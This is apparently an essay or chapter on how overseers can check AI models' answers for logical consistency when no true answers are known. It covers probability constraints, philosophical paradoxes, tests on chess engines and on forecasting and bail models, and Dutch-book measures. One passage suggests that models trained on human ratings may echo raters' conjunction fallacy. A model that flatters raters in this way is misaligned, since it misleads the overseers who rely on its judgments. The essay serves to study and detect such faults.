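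A program can do the grammatical part of the work without a model. Once a sentence has been correctly parsed, the program can compute the signs by van Benthem's procedure, and it will apply the same rules no matter how many nested sentences it processes. A model or a reference work can then supply the facts about words, such as whether every serotonin receptor is a receptor, as short claims that a person can spot-check. This approach would find fewer entailments than a language model working freely, but it suits the preference for soundness that Fluri and colleagues defend. The overseer can make it safer still by keeping the sentences flat, stating any presupposition in both questions, and changing one term at a time.

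## Which kinds of judgment must follow entailment

An overseer who knows that A entails B also knows that B must be at least as probable as A. But overseers ask models for other judgments besides probabilities. The finance director might ask for a yes or no about the receptors, or ask whether a new lab result supports the claim or whether the company should fund another trial. For some of these questions, two answers that seem to violate the constraint can both be right, and flagging them would be a false alarm.

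### Probabilities

Probabilities must follow entailment because, as in the receptor example, when A entails B, the probability of B equals the probability of A plus the probability that B is true and A is not. The same holds for probabilities given any evidence, as long as the evidence is the same for both claims. A model that gives A 0.6, then reads a report of a failed experiment and gives B 0.4, has not violated this constraint.

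The proof assumes only that the probabilities of separate cases add up and that none of them is negative. The constraint can hold even without the first assumption. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that it also holds in several rival systems for measuring uncertainty, including upper and lower probabilities and possibility theory. In possibility theory, a claim is as possible as its most possible case, so a claim that covers more cases can't be less possible. An overseer who thinks a model's exact percentages are spurious and prefers ranges or rough grades can therefore use the same check.

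### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose a model answers yes whenever a claim's probability reaches some fixed threshold t, and no otherwise. If it says yes to A, and A entails B, then

$$t \leq \Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B)$$

so it must say yes to B as well. Philosophers call this single-premise closure: accepting a claim commits you to accepting whatever follows from that claim alone. The overseer doesn't need to know the threshold. It does have to be the same for both questions, though, and a model may demand more certainty for one of them, perhaps because the director has said that money depends on the answer. In that case yes to A and no to B would still include a false answer, but the probabilities behind the two answers could be coherent.

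Multi-premise closure is the stronger principle that whoever accepts several claims must also accept what follows from them together. A model that answers yes whenever a claim's probability reaches a threshold can violate this principle. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so a model with a threshold of 0.95 accepts "this ticket loses" for every ticket. But the claim that all 100 tickets lose is certainly false. Six tickets are enough to produce a violation. The claim that the first k tickets all lose has a probability of 1 − k/100, so the model accepts it for five tickets and rejects it for six. The model then accepts six claims individually but rejects their conjunction, even though each answer applies the threshold to the correct probability.

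Henry Kyburg published this paradox in 1961. David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is closer to what an overseer will meet in practice. In it, a careful author has good evidence for every claim in a book, but knows that long books contain mistakes and apologises for them in the preface. If a model writes a literature review containing 300 claims, and each independently has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The model should stand by each claim when asked about it on its own, and should also say that the review probably contains an error.

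Backes (2017), in *A bitter pill for closure*, presents the lottery and preface paradoxes as a clash between three principles: high probability is enough to justify a belief, justified beliefs are closed under conjunction, and nobody is ever justified in believing a contradiction. Hardly anyone gives up the third. Many philosophers who want to keep the second say that statistics alone never justify believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however good the odds. They also say that knowing you are fallible doesn't justify believing that your book contains an error unless you have some special reason to think so.

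Backes describes a case meant to escape both replies. Someone takes a pill, knowing that it will make about one in 10,000 of their ordinary beliefs false, at random. These beliefs come from perception, memory and testimony, so they don't rest on bare statistics, and the pill is a special reason to expect an error somewhere. An overseer who has measured a model's error rate is in much the same position with the model's answers, which makes it hard to insist that accepting each answer requires accepting that they are all correct.

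Whichever theory of justification is right, an overseer should not penalise a model for accepting each claim in a report while denying that all of them are correct. The penalty would push the model towards endorsing whole reports that there is reason to doubt, or towards rejecting single claims that there is reason to accept. An overseer should count it as a fault when a model answers yes to "everything in this review is correct" and no to one of the claims in the review, because that violates single-premise closure.

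The conjunction check becomes usable again if the model gives probabilities, because the rule about summed uncertainties then limits how far the conjunction's probability may fall. If six tickets each have a 0.01 chance of winning, the probability that all six lose must be at least 0.94, which is its exact value in the lottery. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly rehabilitates conjunction as a "lossy" rule, and the summed uncertainties are the most probability that each use of it can lose. Yes-or-no answers hide that loss. For example, if two claims each just reach a threshold of 0.95, their conjunction is guaranteed a probability of only 0.90.

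### Support from evidence

"Does this result support the claim?" can mean "Is the claim probable given the result?" or "Has the result made the claim more probable than it was?" Only answers to the first question have to follow entailment. The answers can differ because a positive test for a very rare disease, for example, can make the disease much more probable and still leave it improbable. The answer would then be no to the first question and yes to the second.

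Suppose you draw a card from a full pack and see only that it is red. Let A be "it is the ace of hearts" and B be "it is the ace of hearts or any black card". A entails B.

| | Before | After seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| A: ace of hearts | 1/52 | 1/26 |
| B: ace of hearts or any black card | 27/52 | 1/26 |

Seeing red doubles the probability of A and cuts that of B from over a half to one in 26. So the evidence supports A and counts against B. Neither column breaks the constraint, since A is never more probable than B. The change in a probability still adds up over separate cases, but a change, unlike a probability, can be negative:

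$$\Delta \Pr(B) = \Delta \Pr(A) + \Delta \Pr(B \text{ and not } A) = \tfrac{1}{52} - \tfrac{26}{52} = -\tfrac{25}{52}$$

Evidence can support a claim without supporting what the claim entails, even when neither is an "or" statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a company whose revenue went up. This is some evidence that its whole sector is growing, which would entail that a rival's revenue went up too. But the company may have grown by taking customers from the rival. Suppose the sector has two firms, with a 0.20 chance that both grew, 0.35 that only the first did, 0.35 that only the second did, and 0.10 that neither did. On learning that the first firm grew, the probability that both grew rises from 0.20 to 0.36, while the probability that the second grew falls from 0.55 to 0.36. A model's judgment that the news supports "both grew"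 but not "the second grew" would therefore be correct.

Carl Hempel thought in 1945 that support must follow entailment. His special consequence condition requires that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirm anything the hypothesis entails (Huber 2007, *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*). Rudolf Carnap objected that Hempel had confused two ideas, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability and evidence on which that probability exceeds some fixed value. The condition holds for the second idea but, as the card example shows, not for the first.

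Huber finds this reading uncharitable and thinks that Hempel was after plausibility all along but also wanted hypotheses to be informative. A hypothesis that rules out more possibilities is more informative and, for the same reason, less likely to be true. Hempel considered a condition suited to informativeness, under which evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for any stronger hypothesis that entails it. He dropped it because, combined with the seemingly harmless rule that evidence confirms whatever it entails, it implies that any evidence confirms any hypothesis. For example, "the card is red" entails, and therefore confirms, "the card is red or the compound is safe". "The compound is safe" entails the same disjunction, so under the condition a red card also confirms that the compound is safe.

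Plausibility and informativeness can conflict whenever an overseer asks which of two hypotheses is *better*, or which is the better explanation. The more specific hypothesis may well be better even though it is less probable, so entailment doesn't give a fixed order to check. An overseer who wants to know about support can more safely ask how probable each claim was before the result and how probable it is now. The constraint applies to the two claims' probabilities at each of those times, and subtraction gives the change for each claim.

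### What ought to happen, and what would be good

A model that gives advice makes claims about what somebody ought to do. In the standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "ought" follows entailment, so if A entails B and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B. The usual explanation is that something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal situation. If A is true in all of those, so is B.

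The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found that applying entailment to obligations has a consequence many people can't accept. In the version Lindström (2007) discusses in *Ross' paradox*, someone has promised to post a letter and has no excuse for not doing so, so they ought to post it. Posting the letter entails posting it or burning it, so they also ought to post it or burn it. Lindström remarks that this may already seem odd to some people. Persson, in *Alf Ross' paradox*, combines the rule that obligations follow entailment with another plausible principle: if you ought to do one thing or another and don't do the first, you ought to do the second. Together they imply that someone who fails to post the letter ought to burn it.

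Defenders of the rule say the conclusion is true but misleading to say. "She will post the letter or burn it" also follows from "she will post the letter", and it would be just as strange coming from someone who knew she would post it. Listeners expect a speaker to make the most informative claim available, and they hear an "or" after "ought" as offering a choice. On this view, we should give up the principle about doing the second thing, because what happens in ideal situations doesn't settle what to do once you have fallen short.

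Opponents answer that an "ought" is supposed to guide action, and that an instruction one could apparently carry out by burning the letter isn't a weaker version of the original duty. They also have examples without an "or". In a famous one from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, the person best qualified to review a book ought to accept the job and write the review, but would never get round to writing it. Many people think this reviewer ought not to accept, although accepting and writing entails accepting. Critics who give up the rule still need another explanation of why "you ought to post the letter today" seems to commit the speaker to "you ought to post the letter".

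Wanting and goodness raise the same problem, and here it is easier to see where the proof for probability breaks down. Suppose the finance director's company has a contract to launch a drug if the regulator approves it:

- Approval without conditions has a 0.1 chance and would earn 50 million.
- Approval with a demand for costly further trials has a 0.4 chance and would lose 50 million.
- Rejection has a 0.5 chance and would cost nothing.

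The director wants approval without conditions. Approval without conditions is approval. Yet given only that the regulator approves, the company should expect to lose 30 million:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 50}{0.1 + 0.4} = -30$$

Probability sums the cases a claim covers, but expected value averages over them, so a claim that covers more cases can have a lower expected value. If wanting something means expecting to be better off with it than without it, the director wants unconditional approval but doesn't want approval. People who defend the inference for "want" say instead that you want whatever is true in all the outcomes you like best. The director likes unconditional approval best, and it is a kind of approval, so the director does want approval, "just not the kind we'll probably get". Both uses of "want" sound natural.

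An overseer shouldn't use entailment to check a model's "oughts" or its ratings of how good an outcome would be, unless everyone has agreed on a reading that supports the inference. For expected values, the overseer can instead check that the value of B lies between the value of A and the value of "B and not A", since B's value is a weighted average of those two. In the example, −30 lies between 50 and −50.

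### What somebody believes

The director might ask the model whether the company's chemists believe that the compound blocks all three receptors, and then whether they believe that it blocks at least one. Since Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1969, most semanticists have used an account on which a person believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with their beliefs, so belief reports follow entailment. *Monotonicity via mereology in the semantics of attitude reports* (Bondarenko and Elliott, 2026) gives the kind of inference that makes this attractive: if Katya believes that Anton snowboarded last Friday, she believes that he snowboarded.

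The account also implies that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem, but real people don't notice everything their beliefs entail. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. Even very short inferences can sound wrong. If Mitya believes that Jessica married an American philosopher, it sounds wrong to say he believes that she married a linguist or a philosopher. A defender can say, as with Ross's letter, that this report is true but misleading, because it suggests that Mitya has no firm view about which she married. Bondarenko and Elliott doubt that this explains every case. It is also odd to say that *part* of what Mitya believes is that Jessica married a linguist or a philosopher, and they don't see how the explanation would extend to that.

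In their own theory, beliefs have parts, and anyone who holds a belief also holds its parts. They tentatively suggest that a weaker claim is part of a stronger one only if every alternative it mentions follows from the stronger one. "Jessica married an American" passes this test, but "Jessica married a linguist or a philosopher" fails because Mitya's belief doesn't imply that she married a linguist. The test gives a surprising result for the compound if "at least one" is spelled out as "the first receptor, the second or the third". All three alternatives follow from "it blocks all three", so chemists who believe the stronger claim also believe the weaker one. But only one of them follows from "it blocks the first", so the step from there to "at least one" fails the test, even though the first claim entails the second.

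The safest pairs of claims for checking a model's reports about other people's beliefs are those where the second claim just leaves out a detail of the first. Pairs linked by a long derivation are no use, because those people may not have made the derivation.

### The mistake people make

Probability has to follow entailment, but people's judgments of probability often don't. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

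Tversky and Kahneman first suspected that the students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. People have no reason to read it that way when they rate each statement separately, but when 119 others did so on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The share favoring the conjunction was 57% when the plain statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 56% when people chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10. Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students a correct argument for the plain statement and an argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65% found the second more convincing.

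Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the nine-point scale. But when the two statements were among eight to be ranked by probability, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, about the same as undergraduates with no statistics training. Knowing the subject didn't help. Practising physicians ranked possible symptoms for patients in short case descriptions, and on average 91% judged an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one to be more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had not assumed the single symptom was the patient's only one.

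They attribute this to people answering by resemblance. Linda is a poor match for a typical bank teller and a better match for a feminist one. The average rankings of the statements by probability and by resemblance were almost identical (correlation 0.98).

How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends on the setting. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that small payments for correct answers reduced mistakes, and that discussion reduced them sharply, especially in groups of three. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. But people who write online or rate a chatbot's answers mostly work alone and aren't paid for getting probabilities right.

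A language model learns from text that such people wrote, and developers often train it further on human ratings of its answers. If raters find the detailed, typical story more probable, a model can earn higher ratings by agreeing with them. It would then violate the constraint without intending to mislead anyone. If this explanation is right, violations should be most common when the added detail fits the description, and should mostly disappear when a neutral detail replaces it, as in "a bank teller and left-handed". An overseer can test this, but the test needs new characters because a model may have learned the right answer to the well-known Linda problem.

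## Chess engines, sports records and bail: the first tests without known answers

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried consistency checks on three kinds of question whose answers nobody could look up. They asked chess engines to evaluate positions, language models to predict what would happen by 2040, and a language model to judge whether defendants should get bail. In all three areas, they found answers that broke the consistency rules. The chess rules follow from how the pieces move, and the forecasting rules follow from probability theory or the definition of a sports record, but the bail rule is a principle that people can accept or reject.

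### Testing programs whose output nobody can check

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the software-testing method that these checks follow. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but can't easily rule out a shorter one. If all the roads run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and compare the results. The tester can also pick a stop on the route and check that the program's shortest distances to and from it add up to the total.

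Later researchers applied the idea to classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. A loan model is monotone in income if raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never reduces the loan. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) shows that a model can violate monotonicity even when its training data do not. In the paper's example, none of five past applicants got a smaller loan than someone with a shorter work contract. But a decision tree that reproduces all five decisions gives one new applicant a high loan if the contract length is 9 and a medium loan if it is 10.

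Sharma and Wehrheim tested 90 models. Their method fits a decision tree to a model's answers, computes where the tree violates monotonicity, and then tries those cases on the model itself. It found violations in 68 models, compared with 58 and 42 for two methods that generate test cases at random. One of the nine learning algorithms was supposed to guarantee monotone models, but their method found violations in two of the ten models that algorithm produced. The random methods found none in those ten.

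The closest forerunner of the bail test appears in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022). The paper used data on COMPAS, a system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. One of its 12 rules for these data was that predicted risk should not fall when the number of felonies rises. A neural network broke seven of the rules, and a decision tree broke six.

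### Four rules for chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It searches through possible continuations of a position and returns the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. People can see whether Leela wins its games, but they can't tell whether 0.3 is the right number for a particular position. They can, however, recognise pairs of positions that deserve the same number. Fluri and colleagues used four rules:

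- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, making it does not change the expected result.
- **Board transformation:** if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black exchange everything, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended move:** playing the move that the engine considers best should leave its evaluation roughly unchanged.

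These are invariance rules, which require two numbers to be equal, whereas a monotonicity constraint only requires them to be in a certain order. An equality amounts to two monotonicity constraints, since "White can force a win from here" entails the same claim about an equivalent position, and vice versa. But an engine could often break the equalities by small amounts and still always rank a much better position above a much worse one.

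The recommended-move rule is less strict than the others because an engine's evaluation normally drifts somewhat as the end of the game gets closer, and because the rule assumes that the engine has picked a good move. A large change still shows that the engine misjudged the position, the move or both.

For the board transformations, the researchers generated 200,000 random positions without pawns. For each of the other rules, they took 400,000 positions from master-level games. They limited Leela's search to 400 nodes, roughly the number of positions it examines before answering.

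| Rule | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

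Searching more nodes reduced Leela's recommended-move differences. Those above 0.05 fell from 53.9% with a single node, which means no search, to 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. Those above 0.25 fell from 11.2% to 0.2% and then 0.03%.

### Whether an inconsistent evaluation is a fault

Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also broke all four rules. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) got similar results when they tested it on more than 40,000 positions with their own rules. But Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, objected that the engine had searched only ten half-moves ahead, which is very little by current standards, and that many of the positions would never occur in a real game. They reproduced the original results, then found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper on positions from real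 games. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the violations always stopped beyond a certain depth.

They also found that one cause is the arbitrary order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Turning the board changes that order, which affects the lines the engine abandons early. When Martin and colleagues forced the order to match, about 95% of the differences at depth ten disappeared for random positions and about two-thirds for positions from real games. Making this change permanent would slow the engine down without making it play better, so they call the behaviour a feature and not a bug.

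That is a good reason for Stockfish's programmers to leave the code alone. But two equivalent positions can't have different values, so at least one of the evaluations is wrong, and someone who stops the search early may rely on it. An overseer who finds a violation should let the system work longer and ask again. If the violation goes away, the cause was probably too little computation.

The Stockfish studies also included a real monotonicity rule, that replacing a piece with a stronger one never makes a player's position worse. Stockfish rarely broke this rule, but the rule has exceptions. In an endgame study called the Saavedra position, White wins by promoting a pawn to a rook, while promoting it to a queen lets Black draw by stalemate. A checker that applied the rule without exceptions would wrongly report an error when an engine evaluated both positions correctly.

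Language models do much worse than engines on the invariance rules. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. For every model, the two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal when it was legal. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs received two ordinary scores, so an average over those pairs hid most of the failures. An overseer who drops refusals and unusable answers before counting violations will miss failures in the same way.

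### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, most random tests find nothing, so Fluri and colleagues tried an adversarial search, which looks for the inputs on which a model does worst. Their genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards and favours those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between the chosen boards, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

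Each method examined 50,000 boards, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes. Random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of boards, and three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Above 0.75, the rates were 0.01% for random sampling and 0.08% to 0.2% for the algorithm. The algorithm needed Leela's outputs but no access to its internal workings. It can find bad failures, but its rates don't measure how often a user would meet one, because it was looking for unusual boards.

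Access to a model's internals can make the search much more effective. Fluri and colleagues showed this with a small language model that predicts whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involves a rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact of the case, the prediction flipped only if it had started close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact that the model weighted most heavily flipped half of the predictions of no violation and 7% of the predictions of a violation.

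They expect stronger models to fail so rarely that only a directed search will find the failures, and they don't know whether any search can find the important ones efficiently.

### Quantities that can move only one way

The test of monotonicity over time used 50 quantities. Some were sports records and the others were running totals, such as the number of new medicines American regulators will have approved. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast each quantity for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The researchers asked each question several times and took the median answer.

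They scored the answers with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order the years require. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The size of the violation is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

so it runs from 0 to 1. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years costs 0.05. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2, which takes more than one such slip. A model that put five different forecasts in random order would exceed 0.2 in 99 of the 120 possible orders.

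The measure ignores the size of the mistakes. If a model forecasts successive totals of 10,005, 10,004, 10,003, 10,002 and 10,001 Everest climbers, it gets the worst possible score, although the total falls by only four. If it forecasts 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 20,000 and 9,500, it scores only 0.05, although the total falls by 10,500 at the end. Ties can also raise the average violation of a consistent model, though never enough to make a violation strong. A model may reasonably forecast that a record will stand for years, but under the usual treatment of ties, four equal forecasts followed by one improvement score about 0.15. If all five forecasts are equal, the correlation is undefined.

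The other three checks asked for probabilities. A question and its negation should get probabilities that sum to 1, and four wordings of one question should get the same probability. Bayes' rule requires that

$$\Pr(A \mid B)\,\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\,\Pr(A)$$

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. For example, A might be that the Republicans win the presidency and B that they win the popular vote.

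| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The percentages are now out of date, but it is still interesting that GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on three checks and only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks could still reveal faults after models have learned to pass simple ones.

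Part of the gap, however, comes from the scoring. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.05 scored 0.22 and counted as a strong violation. On the negation check, probabilities that missed their required sum by 0.05 scored 0.05. The rows of the table therefore can't be compared. Later researchers replaced such separate scores with a single measure based on betting.

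Chance may explain some of the monotonicity failures. When the researchers made the models' answers more random but took the median of six answers instead of three, GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations fell from 42% to 26% and GPT-4's from 16% to 12%. Their separate test for randomness covered only the paraphrase questions.

GPT-4 also helped write some of the questions, which may have made them easier for it, so Fluri and colleagues regard its results as optimistic. They checked the paraphrases by hand but concede that some could still be read as describing different events.

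They name another limit that applies to forecasts people act on. Suppose everyone trusts a model's forecasts about a bank. If the model publishes a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 60%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 60%. Two copies of the model, asked separately, could give these answers, and each would be accurate if it were the one published. A consistency check would still count the disagreement as a violation.

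### Prompting for one kind of consistency

An overseer can test only a limited list of rules, so it would be reassuring if a model that improved on one rule also improved on the others. Fluri and colleagues tested for this by changing the prompt to tell the models to first write out the opposite question and make sure the two answers summed to 1.

GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo improved on negation and Bayes' rule but got worse on paraphrases. A second prompt instructed the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering, but it did not clearly improve even the paraphrase results it was meant to fix.

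These results give no sign that consistency spreads from one rule to another, but they are only weak evidence that improving one kind makes others worse. GPT-4's increases in paraphrase and Bayes' rule violations come to five sets of questions each. With more random sampling, its paraphrase violations fell from 14.4% to 9.6% under the negation prompt. The researchers left out the monotonicity questions because their answers are quantities, not probabilities. Training a model to be consistent is a stronger test than prompting, and later studies have tried it.

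### A worse record should not help

For the bail test, Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data. They described each one to GPT-3.5-turbo by sex, age, current charge and past record, and asked whether the person should be released on bail. They also made ten variants of each description, five with a worse record and five with a better one. Each variant changed one or two of four details: whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour (a less serious crime), the number of prior crimes, the number of juvenile felony charges, and the number of juvenile misdemeanour charges.

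All the changes in a variant went in the same direction. This matters because many pairs of records have no obvious order. For example, it isn't clear whether one juvenile felony is worse than three adult misdemeanours. But adding a felony and changing nothing else makes a record worse.

In 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%, at least one variant moved the decision the wrong way. Most of these were shifts to or from "undecided", which the model could also answer. The complete reversals were seven cases in which a yes became a no when the record improved, and three in which a no became a yes when it got worse. With more random sampling, the total fell to 21 cases, two of them complete reversals. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because the descriptions contained so few facts that the model could apply a simple rule. They argue that in a real court it would be unacceptable for even one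 defendant to be better off for having committed more crimes.

That argument rests on fairness. The rule that a worse record never helps is a legal norm that does not follow from logic alone, because the judgment that one defendant should get bail entails nothing about a defendant with a different record. Probability theory also does not imply that every additional crime makes reoffending more likely. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why, unlike earlier studies, they did not ask about reoffending. They thought it unlikely, but possible, that beyond some number of crimes one more would lower the true risk. They were certain only that granting bail because of a worse record would be unfair.

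Even as a norm, the rule could have exceptions. If a court runs a supervised treatment programme that accepts only people with a previous conviction, it might rightly release a defendant with one conviction and hold an otherwise identical defendant with none. Christakis and colleagues treat such rules as expectations that users set for a particular application, which seems right. If the people responsible for bail decisions agree on the rule and on what counts as a worse record, a violation shows that the model's decisions break their policy.

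## Forecasts treated as betting prices

Fluri and colleagues scored each consistency rule in its own way, so their figures cannot show whether breaking Bayes' rule is worse than breaking the negation rule. Betting provides a common unit. An evaluator can treat each probability a model gives as a price at which the model must buy or sell hypothetical bets, then measure how inconsistent its answers are by how much a bettor could be certain of winning.

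### Bets that win in every outcome

Suppose the model that gave the receptor answers has to trade at its own prices. A ticket on A, "the compound blocks all three receptors", costs $0.60 and pays $1 if A is true. A ticket on B, "it blocks at least one", costs $0.40 and pays $1 if B is true. A bettor sells the model a ticket on A and buys a ticket on B from it, which leaves the bettor with $0.20 up front.

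| Receptors blocked | Bettor pays out on A | Bettor collects on B | Profit, with the $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| One or two | nothing | $1 | $1.20 |
| None | nothing | nothing | $0.20 |

The bettor profits in every row without knowing any pharmacology. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in a 1937 paper, available in English as *Foresight* (1992). He proved that the probabilities someone states for a finite list of claims are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them.

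No combination of bets can guarantee a profit against coherent prices. If a single probability distribution produces all the prices, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so it can't win in every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half of the result to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

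A bettor can always guarantee a profit against incoherent prices, and the reason is geometric. The model's answers for A and B form the point (0.6, 0.4). The possible outcomes are also points, (1, 1) if the compound blocks all three receptors, (0, 1) if it blocks one or two, and (0, 0) if it blocks none. A coherent forecast is a weighted average of these outcomes, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle with those corners. The model's point lies outside the triangle, so a straight line can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the winning stakes, which here means selling A and buying B in equal amounts. With more claims, the triangle becomes a solid with more corners, and the line becomes a plane.

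Philosophers dispute whether the possibility of a sure loss shows that people ought to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that the same prices would guarantee that person a gain if the bettor took the other side of each bet. Neither objection matters when the bettor's profit is only used to measure incoherence, but a third does. Someone with no idea whether a difficult mathematical statement is true may reasonably give it a probability of 0.5, but if the statement has a proof, a bettor who sells them a bet against it at that price cannot lose. An overseer who includes logical links that take a long proof to establish will therefore record incoherence in a model whose uncertainty was reasonable.

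### Two ways to limit the profit

At fixed prices, a bettor's profit is proportional to the number of ticket pairs traded, so a useful measure has to limit the betting somehow.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to one unit, counting bets for and against a claim alike. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for claim i and bᵢ the stake on it, negative if the bettor is selling. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is the best worst case:

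$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear limits, can solve this exactly. For the receptor answers, the bettor should sell half a unit on A and buy half a unit on B. Halving the profits in the table gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the bettor is sure to make at least 0.1.

No other stakes totaling one unit guarantee a larger profit. If the compound blocked all three receptors with probability 0.5 and none of them otherwise, A and B would each have a probability of 0.5, which is 0.1 away from its price. The stakes could then earn at most 0.1 on average, and the guaranteed profit can't exceed the average.

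The pair (0.5, 0.5) is also the closest coherent forecast to the model's, if distance is measured by the largest change to any one answer. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the distance to the closest coherent forecast. The probabilities that the evidence supports are coherent, so even if no one bets, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by at least the arbitrage profit. For a single pair that breaks the monotonicity constraint, the profit is half the violation, which matches the lower bound on the error derived earlier with simple algebra.

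Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, limit the profit by letting the price move. Their bettor deals with an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it with every trade. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to r earns log(r/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false, using natural logarithms. Moving both receptor prices to 0.5 gives these results:

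| Receptors blocked | Earned on A (0.6 to 0.5) | Earned on B (0.4 to 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.182 | +0.223 | 0.041 |
| One or two | +0.223 | +0.223 | 0.446 |
| None | +0.223 | −0.182 | 0.041 |

The bettor is sure of about 0.041, and no other pair of prices guarantees more. Whenever A entails B and the model puts A higher, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(A)\,p(B)} + \sqrt{(1-p(A))(1-p(B))}\right)$$

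Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match the profit from a forecaster who gives one party a 0.5 chance of winning an election and the other 0.6, because small inconsistencies are no reason to reject a forecaster. The profit from the receptor answers is four times the threshold.

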